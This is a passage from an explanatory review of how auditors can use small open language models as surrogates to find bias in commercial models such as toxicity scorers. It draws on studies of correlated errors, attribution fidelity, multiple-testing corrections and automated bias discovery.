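Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice exam questions on Helm, a leaderboard that includes many commercial models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would have agreed a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 open models and up to ten options per question, the agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

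Accurate models agreed more often, which is a problem for auditors because a small surrogate is usually less accurate than its target. The regression for Helm predicts that two models will agree on about 74% of shared errors if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and on about 58% if one is that far above average and the other that far below. Having the same developer adds only two percentage points.

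Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This may overstate the similarity, because if the human misjudged an applicant, both models would seem to err in the same direction. The errors also concern how well applicants suit a job, not differences in how the models treat groups.

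The chance rate of one third has a similar weakness because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. Suppose 70% of the models that miss a question choose the same wrong answer, and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two unrelated models that both miss it will then agree 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with a different *null model* (the assumption about how independent models would behave), which gave each answer option its own difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

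That doesn't prove the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost unrelated, because the method treated any shared mistake as a sign of a hard question. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models.

An auditor who only wants to choose good queries doesn't need to know why the surrogate and the target fail on the same comments, because the surrogate is useful either way. But if they do so only because those comments are hard, almost any competent model would work just as well, and none would help the auditor find a bias specific to the target.

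### Similar scores, different biases

Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, compared social biases directly. The current version covers 30 open and closed models from four families (LLaMA, Gemma, GPT and Gemini) and more than a million prompts. One of the tests, BBQ, offers a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and "unknown". In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain enough information to decide, so "unknown" is correct. The bias score for these questions is

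100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotypical share of the committed answers − 1),

where a committed answer is any answer except "unknown". A score of 100 means that the model always gives the stereotype, and −100 that it always gives the opposite. The table shows averages over several kinds of bias, before and after *instruction tuning*, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
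|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 11.95 | 15.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.89 | 5.83 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 18.59 | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.36 | 0.15 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.42 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 | – | −4.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | – | 0.21 |

An auditor who used LLaMA 3.2 3B as a surrogate for GPT-4o mini would see strong stereotyping that GPT-4o mini hardly shows on this test. Gemma 3 12B looks like a much better match, but the score can't confirm that, because two models that usually abstain can both score near zero and still have different biases when they do answer. For example, a model that answers "unknown" 98% of the time and gives the stereotype the other 2% scores only 2.

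Jeong and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini often abstained on BBQ's gender questions, but its choices leaned towards women on UnQover, a test with no "unknown" option. A toxicity scorer must score every comment, so forced choices are probably the better guide to how it will behave.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck et al., 2025) reports much closer agreement. The researchers had seven open models and GPT-4o mini write texts about 212 political issues, using 1,000 templates from real users' requests. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the open models, then classified the stance of every text, including those it had written. For each issue, the researchers compared how often two models took each stance, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average divergence between models of different sizes from the same family was below 0.01.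 The largest average for any pair was 0.02, between Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Divergences this small can correspond to large differences between models. If one model writes in favour of a proposal 42% of the time and another 58%, and both otherwise write against it, the divergence is about 0.02. That difference of 16 percentage points would be very large in a fairness audit. Even a divergence just below 0.01 allows a difference of about 11 points.

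The average also hides exceptions. The models differed most on two issues in Chinese politics, mainly because of Qwen 2.5 72B, whose developer is Chinese. Qwen often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the other models were clearly negative. An auditor who used only Qwen as a surrogate could easily have left that issue out of the tests. *IssueBench* measures opinions about issues, and two models with the same opinions could still treat comments about Muslims differently.

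### When the small model is a poor guide

A model's size can affect how biased it is, depending on how the question is posed. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on five benchmarks for bias by gender, race and religion. In the isolated setting, a model decides about one person at a time, such as whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher. In the comparative setting, it has to choose between Mary and James with no other information. Larger models were significantly more biased in nine of the 15 combinations of benchmark and type of bias in the comparative setting, but in only one in the isolated setting.

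If an employer uses a large model to choose between candidates, a small surrogate could therefore understate the large model's bias. A toxicity scorer judges one comment at a time, which is closer to the isolated setting. Marcuzzi and colleagues did not test closed models, and they asked the models they tested to reason step by step, which made the comparative biases stronger.

A small model can also have biases that the large one lacks. In *Lost in Distillation* (2022), Chvasta, Lees and colleagues at Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective API, trained small toxicity classifiers to imitate large ones. They had far more data than an outside auditor could collect. Their largest teacher, with 235 million parameters, scored 28 million comments to train a student with 23 million parameters. The table gives the AUC of both.

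| Test | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comments from Civil Comments | 0.969 | 0.974 |
| HateCheck, a set of targeted test sentences | 0.831 | 0.664 |
| Identity Swaps, a separate set of phrases with interchangeable identity terms | 0.954 | 0.854 |

The student was slightly better than its teacher on ordinary comments but much worse on the targeted tests. The teacher gave "I wish I could date a gay" a toxicity score of 0.16, while the student gave it 0.56. The student also erred in the other direction, giving 0.35 to a sentence telling readers never to trust Black people, which the teacher scored at 0.79. An auditor relying on the student would have wrongly suspected that the teacher scored the first sentence too high, and might have missed the teacher's high score for the second.

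Large models can also have such problems despite good overall accuracy. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) audited four language models used as hate speech classifiers. All had a balanced accuracy above 95% on HateCheck but treated the targeted groups unevenly. An auditor also can't assume that a surrogate that works in one domain will work in another. *HALF* (2025), a benchmark built around realistic uses, found that patterns of bias varied across domains in both open and closed models. The fairness score of one 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model ranged from 0.87 in education to 0.16 in recommendations.

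Chvasta and colleagues suspect that their student models relied more on individual words and less on context than the teacher did. If so, the teacher and students gave ordinary comments similar scores for different reasons.

### Measuring whether two models have the same reasons

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this by deleting parts of the input and comparing how different models' answers changed. They started from the *log-odds*, which for a toxicity classifier would be

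ℓ(x) = log P(toxic) − log P(harmless).

Log-odds of zero mean that the model considers both answers equally likely. The *attribution* of a word or sentence is the amount by which the log-odds fall when it is deleted:

Δℓ = ℓ(full text) − ℓ(text without that part).

Take the comment "The gay couple next door are idiots", with invented numbers:

| Text | Target's log-odds | Surrogate's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
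| Full comment | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Without "gay" | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Without "idiots" | 1.1 | −0.4 |

Both models give the full comment an 80% chance of being toxic. But in the target, "gay" has an attribution of 1.2 and "idiots" only 0.3, while in the surrogate the attributions are 0.2 and 1.8. The target's score depends mainly on the identity term and the surrogate's on the insult. An auditor couldn't tell this from the scores for the full comment.

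*Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds over many inputs. *Attribution fidelity* is the squared correlation between their attributions over all the deletions. Both range from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the variation in one model's values a straight-line fit on the other's values explains.

The auditor needs no access to the target beyond the probabilities of the possible answers. Some companies don't provide these, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 models. They tested eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main benchmark was BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a true-or-false question about it. They deleted each sentence in turn from 3,270 prompts, including the instructions and the question.

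### How well did the open models predict the closed ones?

Across pairs of one open and one closed model, the median prediction fidelity was 0.669 (a correlation of 0.82) and the median attribution fidelity was 0.404 (a correlation of 0.64). The models agreed more on the answer than on which sentences led to it.

"Closed" is a loose term here, because three of the six closed targets were large Llama models, which the researchers ran through an API even though the weights are public. Only half of the 30 pairs involved a GPT or Gemini model.

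Prediction fidelity also varied widely between pairs of models, from 0.097 to 0.845. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens. Its log-odds for true and false statements overlapped heavily, so it was probably too weak at the task to be a useful surrogate.

The difference between the two kinds of fidelity is less striking than it first seems. Part of the prediction fidelity comes from both models giving high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones. That produces a strong correlation even if they disagree about which true statements are most certain. Attributions are differences between two log-odds for nearly the same prompt, so this effect mostly cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among prompts with the same correct answer. These are the medians for open and closed pairs:

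| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| "True", and both models correct | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| "False", and both models correct | 0.150 | 0.489 |

The gap nearly closes within one answer class and reverses when both models are also correct. The last two rows call for some caution because selecting prompts on which both models score on the same side of zero narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower the correlation.

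This matters for the false positive gap, which an auditor calculates only from harmless comments. A high correlation across toxic and harmless comments would be weak evidence that the surrogate can predict which harmless comments the target flags. If moderation scores behaved like the log-odds in the table, using the surrogate's average as a correction would remove only about a third of the variance within the harmless class, compared with two thirds in a mixed pool. Even the mixed pool's correlation is below the 0.89 that this correction would need to match BAFA's saving on GPT-4.1-mini.

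Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94 across all 55 pairs of models. The surrogate that best predicts the target's answers will usually be among the best at predicting its reasons, even if it does neither very well.

Over all pairs, attribution fidelity fell from 0.451 for sentences to 0.168 for single words. Between open and closed models, it was 0.130. Random variation in the APIs' answers can't explain the fall, because it was just as steep among open models that return identical results every time.

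The effects of changing the instructions also transferred poorly between models. On 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another, the researchers replaced the standard instructions with ten alternatives and recorded how each model's log-odds shifted. The squared correlation between two models' shifts averaged only 0.092. It was 0.095 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, even though they come from the same company and had a prediction fidelity of 0.84 on this task. An auditor who finds the prompt wording that makes a small model most biased therefore has little reason to expect the same wording to make the target most biased.

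### Looking inside the surrogate

With an open model, the auditor can also examine *attention weights*, which control how much the model draws on each part of the input. These weights hardly differ between models, which at first makes them seem ideal for an audit. Among the open models, the median squared correlation of average attention was 0.904, and even the 0.5B Qwen attended to much the same parts of the prompt as the others.

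However, an open model's attention predicted almost none of the variation in a closed model's attributions (median squared correlation 0.001). One reason is that attention doesn't show whether a sentence makes "true" or "false" more likely. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at the size of each effect, average attention explained 20% of the variation, partly because every model responds strongly to the question itself. For sentences in the passage, it explained 14% or less.

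The distance a deletion moved the surrogate's final representation of the text was a better internal signal. For passage sentences, it explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. This distance could help an auditor find sentences that are likely to matter to the target, but the auditor would still have to determine the direction of their effect.

### When can the surrogate find the sentence that matters?

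A surrogate does well on some prompts, which the averages obscure. Chlenski and colleagues measured how strongly Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended on a single passage sentence, and called this *support*. Qwen identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time on the third of prompts with the most support, and 47% of the time on the rest. On the top third, a random choice would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question, 63%.

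An auditor can calculate support before sending anything to the target. The surrogate's confidence is a poor substitute for support, because a model can be very confident in an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence. Across the six closed targets, Qwen typically found the right sentence for 57% of the prompts it was most confident about and 61% of the others.

The method worked mainly when the surrogate answered "true". When it answered "false", the success rate on high-support prompts was only 53% to 68%, depending on the target. A single sentence in the passage often justifies a "true" answer, but a "false" answer may depend on something the passage leaves out. Moderation could have a similar problem. If a comment is harmless because it contains no abuse, deleting a word from it won't show that.

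The results on the target's errors are more worrying for a fairness audit. When the target and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, Qwen identified the most influential sentence in 66% to 80% of high-support prompts. When the target was wrong and Qwen was right, the rate fell to between 40% and 49%, no better than on low-support prompts. A surrogate may help explain the false positives it shares with the target, but it gives little insight into the target's other false positives.

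### "The model reacts to the word *gay*"

An auditor might find that deleting "gay" from thousands of comments lowers a small model's toxicity scores. Evidence from *Surrogate Fidelity* suggests that the auditor can't conclude from this that the commercial model reacts to the word. For single words, the median squared correlation between open and closed models was 0.130, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.36.

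That figure may be too pessimistic for this word. It comes from a random sample of words in reading passages, most of which probably have little effect on any model's answer. An identity term could have a stronger and more consistent effect. In their audit of commercial moderation services, Hartmann and colleagues found the same over-flagging of sentences with terms like "Gay" across services, and they suggest that training datasets overwhelmingly label such sentences as hate speech. A small model trained on similar data could well do the same. However, Jigsaw's student model reacted strongly to a harmless sentence with this word when its teacher did not.

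None of the benchmarks in *Surrogate Fidelity* measures fairness. Two test reading comprehension, one tests whether a statement follows from another, and WinoGrande tests common sense with fill-in-the-blank questions. Results varied widely even among these, with a median prediction fidelity over all pairs of 0.224 on WinoGrande and 0.718 on BoolQ. Applying either number to moderation or hiring would be a guess.

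Deleting a word can also give misleading results. Removing "gay" from "The gay couple next door are idiots" leaves a normal sentence, but removing it from "I am gay" leaves an incomplete one. The score may then change because the sentence is incomplete, and two models may handle incomplete sentences differently. Until the auditor tests the commercial model, it is only a hypothesis that the model has a biased reaction to the word.

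### Size, family, architecture and post-training

A small open surrogate and a large commercial target usually differ in many ways. The cleanest evidence is on post-training, because researchers can compare the same model before and after it. Instruction tuning nearly eliminated the measured bias of LLaMA 3.1 8B on ambiguous questions but increased that of LLaMA 3.2 3B. In the smaller model, tuning replaced more anti-stereotypical than stereotypical answers with "unknown", so a larger share of the remaining answers was stereotypical. Jeong and colleagues also compared the internal representations of five models before and after tuning. Corresponding layers averaged at least 0.94 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that small internal changes can accompany large changes in behaviour.

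Similarly, *Surrogate Fidelity* reports that without instruction tuning, Qwen models of every size gave log-odds near zero for both true and false statements. With tuning, the log-odds for true and false statements separated, more clearly in larger models. Much of the agreement between models on this task thus depends on post-training, so an untuned surrogate would probably be a poor choice for a tuned target.

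Evidence on size is less consistent. The best comparisons are within a family, where models usually have similar architectures and training, but even these give different results. *IssueBench* found little difference between sizes, while Marcuzzi and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more biased when forced to choose. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that process images and text. Within the same families, racial bias rose with size when the models wrote stories (r = 0.90) and fell with size when they answered exam-style questions (r = −0.76). So an auditor can't correct a small surrogate's result by assuming that larger models are always more biased or always less biased.

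The Jigsaw experiments give some evidence on architecture. The students in the main comparison were convolutional networks, an older design that detects short runs of words, while the teachers were BERT models. In a smaller set of experiments with a public teacher, the teacher had an AUC of 0.892 on sentences with swapped identity terms, while two convolutional students scored 0.754 and 0.791. A convolutional network trained without a teacher scored 0.774, so imitation doesn't seem to be the main cause of the students' lower scores. A small BERT student scored only 0.760, so the convolutional design alone can't explain them either. Size is a plausible remaining cause, but Chvasta and colleagues don't report how many parameters the small BERT had.

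The effect of model family is the hardest to interpret, because family combines architecture, training data, developer and post-training. On the leaderboard of open models, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more. But models with the same architecture often also share training data or starting weights. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, one model's answers on BoolQ were no better a predictor of another's when the two models came from the same family. The effects of deleting words were more predictable from one model to another within a family, with a median of 0.258 against 0.161 for models from different families.

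*AttriBoT* (2024), a method for speeding up this kind of deletion analysis, relies on that similarity. It uses a small model to estimate how deletions would affect a larger one, preferably from the same family, and reports high correlations when both models score the larger model's own response. Auditors of a commercial model may not have access to a smaller model from its family. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, the only open and closed pairs from one family were Llama 3.1 8B with three larger Llama models. Models from the same developer can also differ in bias. On ambiguous BBQ questions, Google's tuned Gemma 3 12B was almost neutral, while its Gemini 2.0 leaned against stereotypes.

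BAFA's lower coverage on GPT-4.1-mini than on HateBERT doesn't separate these effects either, and nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can vary them one at a time in that model. An auditor can measure how well a surrogate agrees with the commercial model on a particular task, but can't tell from poor agreement whether a larger surrogate, a different architecture or different post-training would improve it.

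## How should a bias suspected from the small model be tested on the large one?

A bias found in the small model is only a hypothesis about the commercial one. The auditor can therefore screen a long list of possible biases on the small model, then use the query budget to test the commercial model for the few that look worst.

### Screening on the surrogate, testing on the target

Suppose an auditor of a toxicity scorer is interested in ten groups, ten kinds of phrasing (such as reclaimed slurs and quoted insults) and two types of error, which are flagging harmless comments and passing abusive ones. That makes 200 bias hypotheses. Each compares comments about a named group with the same kind of comments about a reference group. The first three steps of the audit use only the surrogate:

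1. The auditor runs labelled comments for all 200 combinations through the surrogate and measures each gap.
2. The auditor divides each gap by its standard error, so that chance differences in small samples count for less, and ranks the results.
3. The auditor writes down the ten highest-ranked hypotheses before sending anything to the target.
4. The auditor collects new comments for these ten hypotheses and sends them to the target.
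5. The auditor tests each of the ten gaps, with a significance threshold corrected for ten tests.

Even if the target had no biases, 200 tests at the usual 5% level would produce ten false alarms on average. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less.

The auditor can examine 200 gaps in the surrogate's answers and correct for only the ten tested on the target, because the target's answers played no part in choosing those ten. Correcting for ten would not be enough if the auditor had picked the ten largest gaps in the target's own answers, since some of 200 gaps will be large by chance. If the target treats two groups alike, its answers to new comments will show a significant gap only by chance, and that chance doesn't depend on which hypotheses the auditor took from the surrogate. A bad surrogate fills the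 auditor's list with biases that the target doesn't have, but each of them still has only a 0.5% chance of a false alarm.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) recommends something similar when there are too many subgroups to test. The auditor splits the target's answers in two, uses one part to find subgroups the model may treat unfairly, and tests them on the other. A surrogate can replace the first part, so the auditor can use all the queries to the target for testing.

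The comments in step 4 also have to be new. Suppose the sample about one group happens to contain unusually rude wording. Both models may then flag more of those comments, so the same accident of sampling could put the hypothesis on the list through the surrogate's results and then seem to confirm it in the target's. If the target had no biases and chance errors in the two models' gaps had a correlation of 0.6, reusing the comments would raise the false alarm rate from 0.5% to about 3% per test. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten tests would be about one in four. Similarly, an auditor who trained the surrogate on the target's answers can't use those answers again in the test.

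### How many queries does the short list save?

Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a bias when the target flags 10% of harmless comments about the reference group and 15% about the named group. The usual formula for the number of comments per group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates, z₁ depends on the significance threshold and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. For 200 tests, the threshold is 0.05/200 = 0.00025 and z₁ is 3.66, so n is 4.50² × 87, or about 1,765. The totals below assume the same rates for every hypothesis.

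| Hypotheses tested | Threshold per test | Comments per group | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.00025 | 1,765 | 706,000 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 1,300 | 52,000 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 1,160 | 23,200 |

At 5,000 queries a day, the ten tests would take five days and the 200 tests almost five months. Nearly all of the time saved comes from running fewer tests, since the milder correction reduces the sample for each test by only about a third.

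This comparison somewhat overstates the short list's advantage. An auditor who tests everything can compare all ten groups with the same reference comments, which cuts the total from 706,000 queries to about 388,000. Sharing reference comments saves less for the short list if its hypotheses concern different phrasings.

Matched pairs could save queries in either design. The auditor sends the same comment twice, changing only the group it mentions, and counts the pairs in which the decision changes. Suppose the target flags only the version about the named group in 8% of pairs and only the reference version in 3%. About 580 pairs are then enough for each of the ten tests, half as many as with separate samples. Matching won't work for every phrasing, since a reclaimed slur rarely has an equivalent for another group.

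Detecting a smaller gap takes many more comments. To distinguish 13% from 10%, the auditor needs about 3,000 comments per group for each of the ten tests.

### What the short list misses

Suppose ten of the 200 candidate biases are real and the surrogate's list contains seven of them. If each test has 80% power, the auditor will find an average of 5.6 real biases by testing only the list, compared with eight by testing all 200 candidates. More queries on the listed biases cannot reveal the three real ones that the list omits.

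To estimate how many biases the surrogate missed, the auditor can reserve part of the budget to test hypotheses drawn at random from the 190 that are not on the list. Drawing 19 of them brings the number of tests to 29 and the total to about 80,000 queries. Because the auditor tests a tenth of the unlisted hypotheses and detects 80% of real biases, each bias found this way represents about 12 in the unlisted set.

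This estimate is crude, since there is a 73% chance that the 19 include none of the three missed biases. Even if the tests detected every real bias, finding none among the 19 would still be consistent with up to 26 undiscovered biases at 95% confidence. The reserve is more useful for detecting a surrogate that misses many biases. If 40 real biases were off the list, the auditor would find about three. The auditor could make the estimate more precise by giving the hypotheses just below the cut-off a higher chance of selection and reweighting the results.

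A short list also does badly when a bias is small but widespread. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compares dividing a fixed number of human judgments proportionally among types of prompt with a method that screens every type briefly, then concentrates on the most promising ones and uses only the later judgments in the final test. The screening method detected differences more often when they were concentrated in a few types of prompt, but less often when they were spread across many. Screening on a surrogate uses none of the target's query budget, but a random sample across all phrasings is still a better way to detect whether the target is slightly harsher on a group in every phrasing.

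### Testing as the answers arrive

The sample sizes above are fixed in advance. If the bias is much larger than expected, the auditor would like to stop early, but with an ordinary test repeated after every batch, each check is another chance of a false alarm. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this problem with an imaginary gambler who bets that the model is unfair.

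The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the auditor sends one harmless comment about group A and one about group B, and the wealth changes to

W_t = W_(t−1) · (1 + λ_t · (Y_A − Y_B)),

where Y is 1 if the target flags the comment and 0 if it doesn't. The bet λ_t has to be set before the answers arrive. If the two false positive rates are equal, wins and losses cancel on average, so no betting strategy can be expected to make money. *Ville's inequality* then says that the wealth has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α. Because this holds for the whole course of the audit, the auditor can check after every answer and stop as soon as the wealth gets there. For ten hypotheses with α = 0.005 each, the threshold is 200.

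Suppose the target flags 15% of harmless comments about group A and 10% about group B. With λ = 0.2, the wealth grows by a fifth when the target flags only the comment about group A and shrinks by a fifth when it flags only the one about group B. The wealth takes about 940 rounds on average to reach 200, compared with 1,160 for the fixed sample. If the rates were 30% and 10%, λ = 0.5 would take about 87 rounds. The auditor doesn't know the best λ in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start it at zero and adjust it after each round, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. Their test therefore takes somewhat longer.

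On credit, census and insurance data, repeating a standard permutation test after every batch without a correction was occasionally faster than betting, but only with false alarm rates of around one half or more. With a correction that halved the significance level after each batch, the permutation test was usually slower than betting.

The method can also test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, such as two percentage points. The auditor subtracts 0.02 from the difference in each round, splits the starting wealth equally between two bets, one in each direction, and stops if either stake grows to 2/α times its initial size.

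For a company-wide verdict, the auditor may only need to know whether any of the ten biases exists. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compare ways of combining the gamblers' wealth to test this. With α = 0.05 overall, the Bonferroni rule requires one gambler to reach 200, while the average or the product of all ten only has to reach 20. If every gambler has doubled their money, the product is 1,024 and the auditor can stop, though the average is only 2. But if one gambler has 300 and the other nine have 0.5 each, the product is 0.6 and the average is 30. The product is therefore better when many biases are real, and the average is better when only a few are. Bharti and colleagues construct a test that balances the two. Neither the average nor the product identifies which biases are real, so an auditor who wants to name them still needs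 the individual tests.

### Biases in combinations of groups

Testing ten groups one at a time can miss a bias that affects only a combination of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts all black men and all white women and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so neither comparison shows a gap. A toxicity scorer could similarly overrate the toxicity of comments about Muslim women and Christian men without showing a gap by religion or by gender.

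Checking every combination of attributes is computationally difficult. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes already give about 262,000 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is equivalent to *agnostic learning*, the problem of finding the best-fitting rule in a class when no rule fits perfectly. This is intractable in the worst case, even for simple "and" combinations. Collecting enough data is a smaller obstacle, because the amount needed to estimate all the gaps grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

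The equivalence also suggests a practical approach, since standard learning methods often do well on real data even when the problem is hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for mistreated subgroups in a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. An auditor with a surrogate could train a small decision tree to predict which harmless comments the surrogate flags, using only the identities mentioned in the comments. Each branch with a high flagging rate is then a hypothesis to test on the target. The tree has to stay small, because any imperfect model is unfair to the "group" made up of exactly the people it misjudged.

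Bonferroni can be needlessly strict when the auditor is testing many overlapping subgroups. Cherian and Candès instead use the *bootstrap*. The auditor resamples the target's answers with replacement many times, recalculates every subgroup's gap each time, and uses the largest deviations to set bounds that hold for all subgroups at once. Overlapping subgroups share many answers, so their errors are correlated, and the bootstrap accounts for this.

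To certify that the model is fair to a subgroup, they require bounds that are all correct at once, because a false certificate could leave people unprotected. To flag a suspected problem, they accept a looser standard, the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. On the COMPAS reoffending scores of 6,781 defendants, they flagged subgroups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. Nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25 was flagged, and among African-American defendants the problem was concentrated in the young. An auditor deciding what to investigate next could use the false discovery rate to draw up a short list, while one who plans to accuse a company of a particular bias has reason to prefer Bonferroni.

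### Have surrogates led auditors to real flaws?

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) audited risk-scoring models they couldn't query. They had only records of people's characteristics, risk scores and later outcomes. They trained one transparent model to imitate the scores and a second to predict the outcomes, then looked for characteristics that affected the two models' predictions differently.

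The method worked on scores whose workings were known. On a simple score for police stops in New York, the imitation recovered the three weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other features a weight of zero. The Chicago police had published 16 features but said their score used only eight, and the imitation gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex.

The results for COMPAS were less certain. The imitation assigned African-American defendants more risk than their outcomes warranted and white defendants less. But it was typically off by about two points on a ten-point scale, and more flexible models did no better. Adding 3,000 people barely reduced the error. The imitation's errors were also correlated with those of the outcome model, which suggests that the real score used information missing from the data. The racial difference is therefore a good hypothesis about how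 COMPAS works, but not proof. For Lending Club loans, the imitation suggested that the company's score had responded only weakly to mortgage holders' higher default risk in 2007 and 2008, perhaps because the company updated it slowly.

*Latent Imitator* (2023) used a surrogate of the target's decision boundary to find individual inputs that the target treated differently when a protected attribute changed. Adding this technique to existing search methods produced about 1.65 times as many such inputs. The surrogate was a poorer match on a credit dataset, where its AUC against a neural network's decisions was only 0.68.

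Neither study planted flaws in the targets, so neither could count how many its method missed. Liu and Yang (2026) did plant flaws, in a blinded test reported in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke and made three flawed copies of each. A flaw was an underestimated risk for some subgroup, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models, including the originals, three times each, using only their predictions, and wrote a simple surrogate formula for each one.

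The audits found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A script the researchers wrote for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The language model's prompt also named the three kinds, and most of the flaws were large, so the test doesn't show how well it would find a subtle or unexpected bias.

False alarms were common. The audits reported 1,132 problems, of which a program could check 1,089, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failures described something that was in the model but too small to pass, while 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find. The clean models drew more reports than the flawed ones, an average of 17 per run compared with ten. When the audit found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first. But on the clean models, the first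 item passed the check in only six of the 21 runs that reported any problems, so a hypothesis at the top of a list may just be the strongest of several weak ones.

### Generating the hypotheses automatically

The methods so far rely on the auditor to think of the groups and phrasings. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model do this from 30 sample inputs, such as loan applications. The model never saw the target's answers, so using its guesses to choose what to test left the later tests valid, as screening on a surrogate does. For each suspected bias, a language model wrote pairs of applications that were meant to differ only in the relevant detail. A check then discarded 42% of the suspected biases because their pairs also differed in other ways.

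The researchers then sent the pairs to the target in batches of increasing size. They applied a Bonferroni correction, stopped early when the evidence was strong, and dropped hypotheses with little chance of reaching significance. Early stopping saved about a third of the queries.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The method rediscovered known biases by gender and race, and found some that earlier audits hadn't tested for. For example, one model favoured applicants who speak Spanish, and two others favoured formally written loan applications. Every gender bias it detected favoured women, so an auditor who had tested only for bias against women would have missed them all. The effects in hiring were around three to five percentage points. The researchers also planted 40 secret biases through a model's instructions, and the method found 34 of them.

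Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for biases that models don't admit to, so their pipeline discarded any that the target cited in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed. A fairness auditor would need to remove this filter, because an applicant rejected for their religion is no better off if the model gives that as the reason.

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using a small model as a surrogate. The researchers looked for biases in language models that judge which of two answers is better, and ran the search on small open models because closed ones would have cost too much. A larger model rewrote the worse answer to exploit a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. The larger model then examined the small model's mistakes and explanations for signs of new biases, which the researchers tested on a separate dataset.

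Lai and colleagues used ten biases first found in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in a harder benchmark, on which GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time. This is limited evidence that a small model can expose a large one's weaknesses, because the researchers kept only examples that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong. Some of GPT-4o's errors may reflect that selection rather than the ten biases. The test for validating biases in the small model was also lenient. It counted a bias as valid if it raised the error rate at all, which a rewrite with no real effect would do about half the time. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had the most validated biases, 48, although its error rate before any rewriting was already 48.6%, close to random guessing.

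*RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for biases in reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. It started from 50 pairs of answers, tested suspected biases on altered answers, and kept six, including preferences for prestigious language and needless elaboration.

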